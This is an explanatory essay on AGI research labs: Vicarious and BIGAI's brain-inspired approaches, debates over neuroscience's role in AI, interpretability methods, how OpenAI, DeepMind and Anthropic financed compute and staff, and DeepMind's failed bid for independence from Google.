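
### Vicarious

Dileep George left Numenta and founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. They attracted much richer backers, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos (SiliconANGLE, 2017). George also believed that the neocortex held the key to general intelligence, but he wanted to build in more of its structure. "Nature created a scaffold over millions of years of evolution," he told Live Science. He expected a program that started with the right structure to learn from very few examples.

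The company's main result was the recursive cortical network, a program for recognising objects in pictures. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, as some cells in the visual cortex seem to. It represents a letter A, for example, as short pieces of outline, each of which can shift a little. Sideways connections make neighbouring pieces shift together, so the A can lean or stretch without breaking apart.

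The program first works upwards from edges to contours to letters that might be present. It then works back down, tracing where each candidate's outline should be and checking it against the picture. Finally, it picks the set of letters that best explains the whole picture. If one letter covers part of another, it can treat the missing strokes as hidden by the letter in front.

Vicarious tried this on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. It announced in 2013 that it could solve them, but published no paper at the time. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 such claims. Vicarious published the details in *Science* four years later.

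Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reported that a single model solved 66.6 per cent of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of BotDetect's, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. A CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve it 1 per cent of the time. People solved 87.4 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science. HotHardware's *AI Inspired By Human Visual Cortex Demolishes Annoying CAPTCHA Prompts* reported that the program needed five training examples per character, while a rival neural network needed about 50,000 times as many. Vicarious reported a 300-fold advantage in training-data efficiency on a separate test of reading text in photographs.

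The rival networks were more accurate when they had enough data. In 2014 a Google team led by Ian Goodfellow reported 99.8 per cent accuracy on the hardest type of reCAPTCHA, using an ordinary deep network. Google owned reCAPTCHA and had plenty of examples. But ordinary networks did badly when Vicarious changed the spacing between the letters, whereas its own program was hardly affected. That advantage matters a great deal when examples are scarce, though a company with millions of them can include every spacing in the training data.

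Vicarious moved into software for industrial robots, which have to handle new objects without long retraining. Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious in 2022, reportedly for about $100 million. George and some of his researchers went to DeepMind.

### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with backing from the Chinese state. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The institute recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities. It has room for 1,000 staff and works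 closely with Peking and Tsinghua Universities, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*.

BIGAI's theory concerns the mind more than brain cells. Its approach, which it calls "small data, big tasks", draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology. Zhu compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words, and wants a system more like a crow, which works out how to reach its own goals. He lists three requirements for general intelligence in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025): a system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values.

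Zhu describes an agent as a point in a space with three parts, $(C, U, V)$. $C$ is the agent's cognitive architecture, the way it reasons and makes decisions. $U$ covers what it understands and can do, and $V$ is the set of values that motivate it. If a baby is crying, an agent needs $U$ to recognise the distress and know how to comfort the baby, and $V$ to want to do so.

The institute's best-known result is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who looks three or four years old and lives in a simulated world. BIGAI assesses her with the Tong Test, which it modelled on developmental tests for infants. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reprints a *Science* article, partly paid for by the institute, that calls her the world's first AGI agent. The evidence for that claim is thin. BIGAI designed the agent and the test around the same framework, so even a high score would need confirmation from an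 independent test.

The same article presents DeepSeek's cheap model from January 2025 as good news for Zhu, who had rejected large language models partly because they cost too much. But DeepSeek's model is itself a large language model, trained on trillions of words, so its low cost weakens that part of his case. BIGAI has also moved somewhat away from its original path, and its recent papers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, include several on language-model agents and reasoning.

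### Brains or more compute

The best-known argument against building in this much structure is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observed that the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, while researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount. Building human knowledge into a program improves it quickly, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and programs that rely on general methods such as search and learning overtake it. Sutton thought this had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should stop building in ideas about space or objects and build in only the methods that can discover such ideas.

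The recursive cortical network's separate outlines and surfaces are the kind of built-in structure Sutton had in mind. Later work on images supports him. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over a picture, grew out of research on the cat's visual cortex. In 2020 a team at Google compared them with transformers, which have much less built-in structure for images. The convolutional networks did better when trained on about a million images, but the transformers overtook them with 300 million. Built-in structure helped most when data were scarce, as it had for Vicarious.

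Sutton's argument is weaker against borrowing a general learning method from the brain, and his own work drew on studies of animal learning. Hawkins was also looking for a general method. But as *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) acknowledges, nobody knows exactly how brains adjust their connections when they learn, so engineers don't yet have a complete method to copy.

Many neuroscientists, and some leading AI researchers, think that progress in AI will need more ideas from biology. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) called for large public investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI. Its 27 authors included Hawkins, Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perceiving and moving, which all animals share, and that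 if researchers could match those skills, the remaining step to human intelligence would be fairly small.

"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposed an "embodied Turing test". In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the new version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers could begin with worms and flies and work up to primates, using the detailed records of behaviour and brain activity that neuroscientists already have.

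Critics often reply that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answered that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match everything a bird can do. Anyone building a machine to fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study birds.

That is a reasonable argument for robots, but AI has not developed in the order the 2023 paper recommended. Language models learned to write software and solve open problems in mathematics without first acquiring the skills of a mouse. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) accepts this. The paper, which came out of a workshop of about 70 researchers and officials, argues that scaling alone is unlikely to fix three weaknesses: AI deals badly with the physical world, does not keep learning after training, and uses too much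 energy and data.

A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. The 2023 paper puts the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times as much. The 2026 paper puts the figure for a frontier model at around 50,000, about 14,000 times as much as the brain. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a lab can copy a trained model any number of times and because evolution did part of the brain's training in advance.

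The disagreement about learning is mostly over whether existing workarounds will be enough. A model can look things up in documents, use tools and process millions of words at once, but none of this changes its weights. Zador and colleagues regard these methods as a poor substitute for the brain's combination of fast and slow learning. Many AI researchers think a large enough model may not need to keep learning at all. The 2026 paper's claim that language models have no internal signal that they are making something up is probably too strong. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found features inside Claude that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and traced some invented answers to errors in that mechanism.

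*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers keep today's large models and add the ability to act, a way of building complex ideas from simpler parts, and a memory for particular events. The economist Brad DeLong accepts Sutton's lesson but asks what range of problems it applies to (DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*).

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* accepts that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, and looks to the brain for training signals instead. It builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the neocortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part is mostly innate and supplies the rewards.

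Byrnes's theory must also explain how innate circuits can respond to ideas that are not innate. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no gene can specify "admired colleague". He proposes that other circuits learn to predict the steering part's reactions from the person's thoughts. In his account, a baby laughs when tickled because it senses a little danger in a safe situation. As the child grows, the predicting circuits link that reaction to more abstract cases, such as a joke.

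This account fits a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would put most of the innate detail. The predicting circuits are still hypothetical. Asterisk also concedes that if language models can reach general intelligence without such a design, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Unlike Vicarious's approach, the theory is compatible with Sutton's essay, because it leaves the learning to a general method and concerns only what that method should learn from.

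### What citations can measure

Citations give some indication of how much neuroscience still shapes AI. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced citations from 1950 onwards and found that AI papers had come to rely most on mathematics and computer science. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, described a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" in his *evolution of AI*. Citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990, according to New Savanna (2024), a blog that discusses the study's charts. The fields had therefore already separated when the AGI labs were founded.

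Research on language shows a similar trend. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) found that papers on language processing had drawn on a narrowing range of fields since 1980. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that their links to other fields were concentrated in linguistics, cognitive neuroscience and psychology. Both findings can be true. If a paper cites 40 works, including four from outside computer science, and two of those four are from psychology, psychology supplies half the outside citations but only 5 per cent of the total.

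Citations are a crude measure of influence. Of DeepMind's two papers on replay in Atari games, only the later one, in *Nature*, mentioned the brain, probably partly because the journal has a wider readership. Older influences also drop out of reference lists. In the 2026 comparison, computer vision drew over 40 per cent of its outside knowledge from engineering, even though convolutional networks began with work on the visual cortex.

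The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page summarises a more recent analysis that found a growing but narrow connection between neuroscience and AI, mostly involving tools. One commentator there argues that citation counts understate neuroscience's influence, because people carried many of the ideas from one field to the other.

People also disagree about what counts as influence. The 2026 NeuroAI paper traces the transformer's attention mechanism to the way the cortex selects what to process, while according to Asterisk the transformer owes little to the brain. Both views have some historical support. Some early attention models for images imitated eye movements. But the transformer came from work on machine translation, where researchers introduced attention in 2014 to solve an engineering problem. Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers.

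### Cognitive science at the language-model labs

Labs that build language models now use cognitive science mainly to examine models they have already trained. Psychologists have spent decades designing tests for minds they can't look inside. Many of these tests are written questions, so researchers can give them to a language model with little change.

In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether language models, like people, reason better about things they find believable. People often accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers", even though the conclusion, while true, does not follow. The models tended to make the same kind of mistake. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reports more generally that language models' errors often resemble human biases. A matching error doesn't show that a model reasons as people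 do, since it may have learned the pattern from human writing. Famous tests also appear in the training data, so researchers have to write new versions.

The labs have also borrowed methods from neuroscience for studying a network's internal activity. Neuroscientists had found cells in patients' brains that each responded to a particular celebrity, whether in photographs, drawings or writing. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers found a similar unit in a network trained on images and captions. The unit responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

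Most units are harder to interpret, because each takes part in representing many unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers approached this with a method that descends partly from a 1996 model of the visual cortex by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Olshausen was later among the authors of the 2023 NeuroAI paper. The method describes the network's activity at one moment, $x$, as a sum of a few patterns $d_i$ from a large collection, each with a strength $a_i$. It chooses the patterns and strengths to make this quantity as small as possible:

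$$\Big\|\,x - \sum_i a_i d_i\,\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the error in the description. The second grows with the strengths, so it penalises using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Olshausen and Field applied the idea to photographs of natural scenes, and the patterns became short edges at particular angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023 Anthropic applied it to 512 units of a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 patterns, including separate ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences.

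Researchers can then strengthen a pattern and see what changes, much as a neuroscientist might stimulate a group of cells. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. Zador and colleagues note that more recent work suggests language models may also develop internal representations of some emotions, but they doubt that a chatbot that sounds caring actually cares.

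## How the labs paid for computing and staff

OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year. In 2024 it spent nearly $7 billion on compute alone, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Hardly any donor or early investor could have paid that much. As costs grew, the labs went from depending on rich individuals for money to depending on large technology companies, and then on customers and the stock market.

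### Rich believers and venture funds

DeepMind's first backers already took general intelligence seriously. Peter Thiel, who put in most of the first money, was drawn to AI partly because it was unpopular with other investors. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, invested later. DeepMind had reportedly raised more than $50 million by the time Google bought it.

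These investors were willing to wait for a product, but the lab needed them to keep paying. By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest any more, because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The same money now bought a much smaller share of the company, but "too mainstream" was an odd objection when so few people were investing in AI. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising, and losing Thiel made a sale more attractive. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but without Thiel's support it was doubtful that he could raise enough to run it, whereas Google could plainly afford the compute.

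Rich believers also funded Anthropic in its early years. Tallinn led its first round, of $124 million, in 2021. In 2022 the lab raised $580 million, including about $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Anthropic kept the money, and the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold FTX's stake of about 8 per cent in the lab to new investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

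Venture funds have since invested much more in labs without a product. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding in 2024 and another $2 billion the next year, at a valuation of $32 billion. The two rounds together were still less than OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. DeepSeek had no outside investors at first because its founder's hedge fund paid its costs.

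### OpenAI's donations

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said backers including Altman, Musk, Thiel and Amazon's cloud division had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them that a number so far below Google's and Facebook's budgets would sound hopeless. He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

OpenAI later said it had received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13 per cent of the $1 billion announced. Musk gave approximately $44 million of this between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. That was about a third of the total, so the lab lost its largest donor when he fell out with the other founders and left the board in 2018.

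OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, which donors could still cover. But that year its leaders worked out that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. In 2019 they set up a company under the nonprofit that could sell investors a share of its profits, up to a cap.

### DeepMind's losses

After 2014 Google paid DeepMind's bills. The accounts DeepMind still has to file in Britain show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Staff and related costs rose from £398 million to £467 million, about two-thirds of its spending in 2019. The accounts show less about compute, because they don't include what Google's chips would have cost an outside customer.

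By 2019 DeepMind owed other Alphabet companies about £1.1 billion, including interest, and Alphabet cancelled the debt. A year later DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, because its revenue had tripled from £266 million to £826 million. All that revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research. In effect, Alphabet chose whether DeepMind made a profit, so DeepMind's losses and profit are poor measures of what its research was worth.

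Under Google, Hassabis did not have to raise money, but Google's management set his budget. DeepMind's founders discussed plans for $5 billion and then $15 billion in long-term funding as part of a bid for more independence, but neither plan went ahead.

### Investors that sell computing

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed in early 2023 to invest another $10 billion. OpenAI spent much of this money on Microsoft's cloud service.

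Such a deal costs the investor less than the amount invested. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the investor's servers, which cost $600 million to provide. The cloud company has paid $600 million for shares priced at $1 billion, and it can report $1 billion in sales. The lab gets computing it would have had to buy anyway, but it can't spend the money at a cheaper supplier. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that these partnerships required AI developers to spend much of the investment with the investor.

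The arrangement made OpenAI dependent on a single supplier for computing. In 2024 Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used for training, research and serving its customers, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models in its own products, which made it a competitor as well as a supplier and shareholder. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held 27 per cent of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit that had founded it.

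Anthropic took money from two rival cloud companies. Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025. Anthropic trains its models on chips from both. Its partners received few votes in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, records that strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting stock. They can still influence the lab through the supply and price of computing, but having two suppliers has put Anthropic in a better position to bargain than OpenAI was.

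OpenAI has also divided its business among several suppliers. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Amazon promised up to $50 billion of that, part of it subject to conditions, and the chipmaker Nvidia promised $30 billion. Both companies sell computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from SpaceX, which now owns Musk's lab, xAI.

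### Sales and the stock market

Since 2025, customers have paid a growing share of the labs' costs. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its spending on compute and infrastructure also rose, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

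Anthropic had tried to be careful with its spending. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, which listeners took as a reference to OpenAI's spending on data centres. Investors at first rewarded his restraint. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had made investors less eager to buy its shares. But taekim's newsletter article *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argued that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow and would suffer for it.

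The third-quarter results partly support that view. Anthropic used $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and such contracts cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Nolan's figures show the change from one quarter to the next:

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
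|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term computing. But its expenses also include $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

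Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If a $10 billion note converts into a fixed number of shares and those shares double in value, the company has to record a $20 billion debt and a $10 billion loss, although it has spent no cash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

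Anthropic's future bills are a more serious matter. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, it would earn about $68 billion in revenue over a year, slightly less than the amount due, and it would also have to pay its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is in no immediate danger, but the commitments make sense only if its sales keep growing quickly. The company has now taken the kind of risk Amodei criticised, although it has far more revenue to cover it than it had a year earlier.

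Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May, Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

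OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, but in September Sam Altman ruled out going public that year. He called it "an ill-advised moment" because of everything happening with AI safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He may well have meant it, but there were also commercial reasons to wait, since a private company can have a bad quarter without an immediate fall in its share price. American technology shares fell in early December on news that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target, according to a headline carried with 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

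Public shareholders and long contracts also make it harder for a lab to slow down. If Anthropic paused its research for safety reasons, it would still have to pay its data centre providers, and it would have to explain the lost sales to investors who had bought shares expecting growth.

### Experiments and final training runs

A lab uses compute to run small experiments, generate training data and train models that it never releases. The final training run, which produces the released model, takes only a small part of the total.

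Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion as that year's share of research computing costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the costs were spread over two years, which brings the full cost of research computing to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion.

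It then worked out what the released models should have cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. With 60,000 processors, 120 days and $2 an hour, for example, the run would cost:

$$60{,}000 \times 120 \times 24 \times \$2 \approx \$346 \text{ million}$$

The final training runs cost roughly $500 million in total, about a tenth of the $5 billion. These figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended. But the final runs' share depends little on how OpenAI spread the research cost. If that cost was only $1 billion, the share rises to about 12 per cent.

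Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese labs that had published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong:

| Lab | Research and training compute in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Labs behind the leaders may spend less on experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three labs are too few to settle it. The shares measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because processors often sit idle between experiments.

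OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, it split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers.

### Could a nonprofit have paid?

OpenAI's leaders have long argued that donations could never have covered the computing they needed. Musk agreed in December 2018, when he told them by email that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year immediately.

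That was an exaggeration for the next couple of years. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's final training run, in 2020, at around $5 million, which OpenAI's donors could have paid. But Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, nearly as much as all the donations OpenAI ever received. If final training runs took a tenth of research computing then, as they did in 2024, GPT-4 cost about $1 billion in total.

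Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, has published what looks like evidence on the other side. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training, has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. Denain and Wu's formula turns that number into a price:

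$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{P \times U \times 3600} \times p$$

Renting processors for a computation costs $Cp/(3600PU)$, where $C$ is the number of operations, $P$ is the most operations a processor can do in a second, $U$ is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and $p$ is the rent per processor per hour. With $C = 10^{26}$, $P = 9.89 \times 10^{14}$, $U = 0.3$ and $p = \$2$, the cost is about \$190 million, which several charities could afford.

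Other evidence supports Kaplan. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each generation of GPT until GPT-5, which took less than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and under $3 million in two.

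Kaplan also compared three Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning in the second stage. 自由時報 points out that this stage also needs compute and that Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the progress came from better methods alone.

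Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers need a great deal of computing to discover better algorithms. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses a simple model of this:

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

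In this model, a nonprofit with the same researchers as a rival but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 per cent as fast, since $0.1^{0.45} \approx 0.35$. The exponents are guesses, and they may overstate the smaller lab's progress because some improvements hardly show up in small experiments. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a small run and four times more efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that could afford only the small run would probably drop the method.

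Donations would have paid for a respectable lab some way behind the leaders. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, only a little more than OpenAI's donors gave in total. But OpenAI wanted to be first and was competing with Google, and even a careful lab at the front needs far more than donors gave. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had spent about $10 billion of investors' money, some 77 times OpenAI's donations.

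A nonprofit can also sell services and borrow, as many hospitals and universities do. ChatGPT would have earned money under any legal form, but OpenAI needed billions of dollars before its release in November 2022, while the company still had little income to borrow against. It needed investors who would risk losing their whole investment in return for a share of the profits, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors or offer to staff.

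## A lab owned by a large company: DeepMind and Google

In January 2014 DeepMind's founders and investors sold all their shares to Google. The sole owner of a British company can normally appoint and dismiss its directors, so the founders could keep control of their work only if Google signed away part of that power. They spent most of the next seven years trying to persuade Google to do this.

### The terms of the sale

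Google has never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million. Hodson later gave $600 million, and three people told Reuters it was about $650 million. The founders could set conditions because Facebook also wanted the company. Efrati reported that Google had agreed to create an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from Google. Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms also ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

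Hodson reported in 2019 that the ethics board was backed by a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drew it up, and DeepMind and Google signed it in the year before the sale. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created it. One of Hodson's sources thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said that all three founders sat on the board.

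The agreement's weakness was that it covered AGI, and nobody had agreed what AGI was. If DeepMind had built a program that wrote software better than most engineers but could not run a business, the founders might have called it AGI and sent it to the board, while Google might have called it a product and sold it. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell who would have decided. Google owned whatever DeepMind made before AGI, including AlphaGo.

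### One meeting at SpaceX

Google did not mention the ethics board when it announced the purchase. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed, but three years after the sale they still refused to say who belonged to it or whether it had ever met, according to The Guardian.

The board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had argued about AI at Musk's birthday party a few weeks earlier, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). At the meeting, Suleyman warned that AI would spread disinformation and destroy jobs, and that the public would blame Google. Page thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

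A second meeting would probably have had little to decide, because the board's main power concerned a technology that did not exist yet. Until it did, the board could only talk. Also, the people who knew enough about AI to judge DeepMind's work, and were rich or famous enough to stand up to Google, were often people who might start a rival. Within four months, Musk had helped to found one, OpenAI. After that, DeepMind had good reason not to tell outsiders what it was building.

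### Project Mario

Google announced in the same month that it would become part of a new holding company, Alphabet. Businesses far removed from search and advertising would become separate companies within Alphabet, each with its own chief executive. Google's self-driving car unit soon became one, called Waymo, and Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind.

In March 2026 the magazine *Colossus* published the fullest account of what followed, by Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. The campaign for independence was code-named Project Mario. One of its main proposals was a 3-3-3 board for DeepMind, with three insiders, three Alphabet representatives and three independent members.

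A decision would need five of the nine votes. If DeepMind's three members wanted to delay a dangerous system and Alphabet's three wanted to release it, the side that won over two of the independents would win. Neither side could decide alone, which was a large improvement on having one owner with every vote. The choice of independents would have mattered a great deal. The contract behind the board would have mattered too, because an owner who keeps all the shares can usually vote directors out.

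By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. It does not normally oblige anyone to complete the deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive when Page moved up to run Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google. A Reuters investigation published in November 2025 found that other executives, including Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, had made the same argument. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

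From a shareholder's point of view this was a strong objection, because Google already used machine learning in search, advertising and translation. The founders also argued that AGI would be the most important invention in history, which gave Google more reason to keep the people most likely to build it.

The founders then considered leaving altogether, with $5 billion from outside backers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had also helped fund OpenAI, offered $1 billion. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million, so running it cost about £336 million, or roughly $430 million. At that rate $5 billion would have lasted more than 11 years. But DeepMind's costs had more than doubled by 2019, and at the new rate the money would have lasted a little over five years. An independent DeepMind would also have had to pay the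 market price for computing.

The founders also wanted a new kind of legal body, a global interest company, with no shareholders or dividends. British law already has something similar, the company limited by guarantee, which many charities use. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Without shares, no owner could vote out the board or sell the company, which would have dealt with the main weakness of the 3-3-3 board. But Alphabet would have had no stake in the lab it had bought, and its return on any further money would have depended entirely on what the contract let it do with DeepMind's technology.

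In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the planned separation, and then had to withdraw the announcement. Three people told Reuters about what was probably the same event, a retreat in Scotland that year at which the leaders said they were going to break away from Google. Announcing the separation before Google had signed anything was a serious mistake, because it raised the staff's hopes without committing Google to the plan.

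Another term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, a huge sum at the time. DeepMind ended up getting about as much without any independence. In the five years to 2024, other Alphabet companies paid it more than $7.8 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion a year, according to its British accounts. The 2018 deal would have offered security, because a ten-year commitment is much harder to cut than an annual budget. But unless it also guaranteed access to Google's chips, DeepMind would have struggled once the cost of training large language models rose sharply.

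### Who could walk away

If the talks failed, Google would still own DeepMind's code, patents and name, and the staff would still work for one of its subsidiaries. If the founders left, they could take only the people who chose to go with them.

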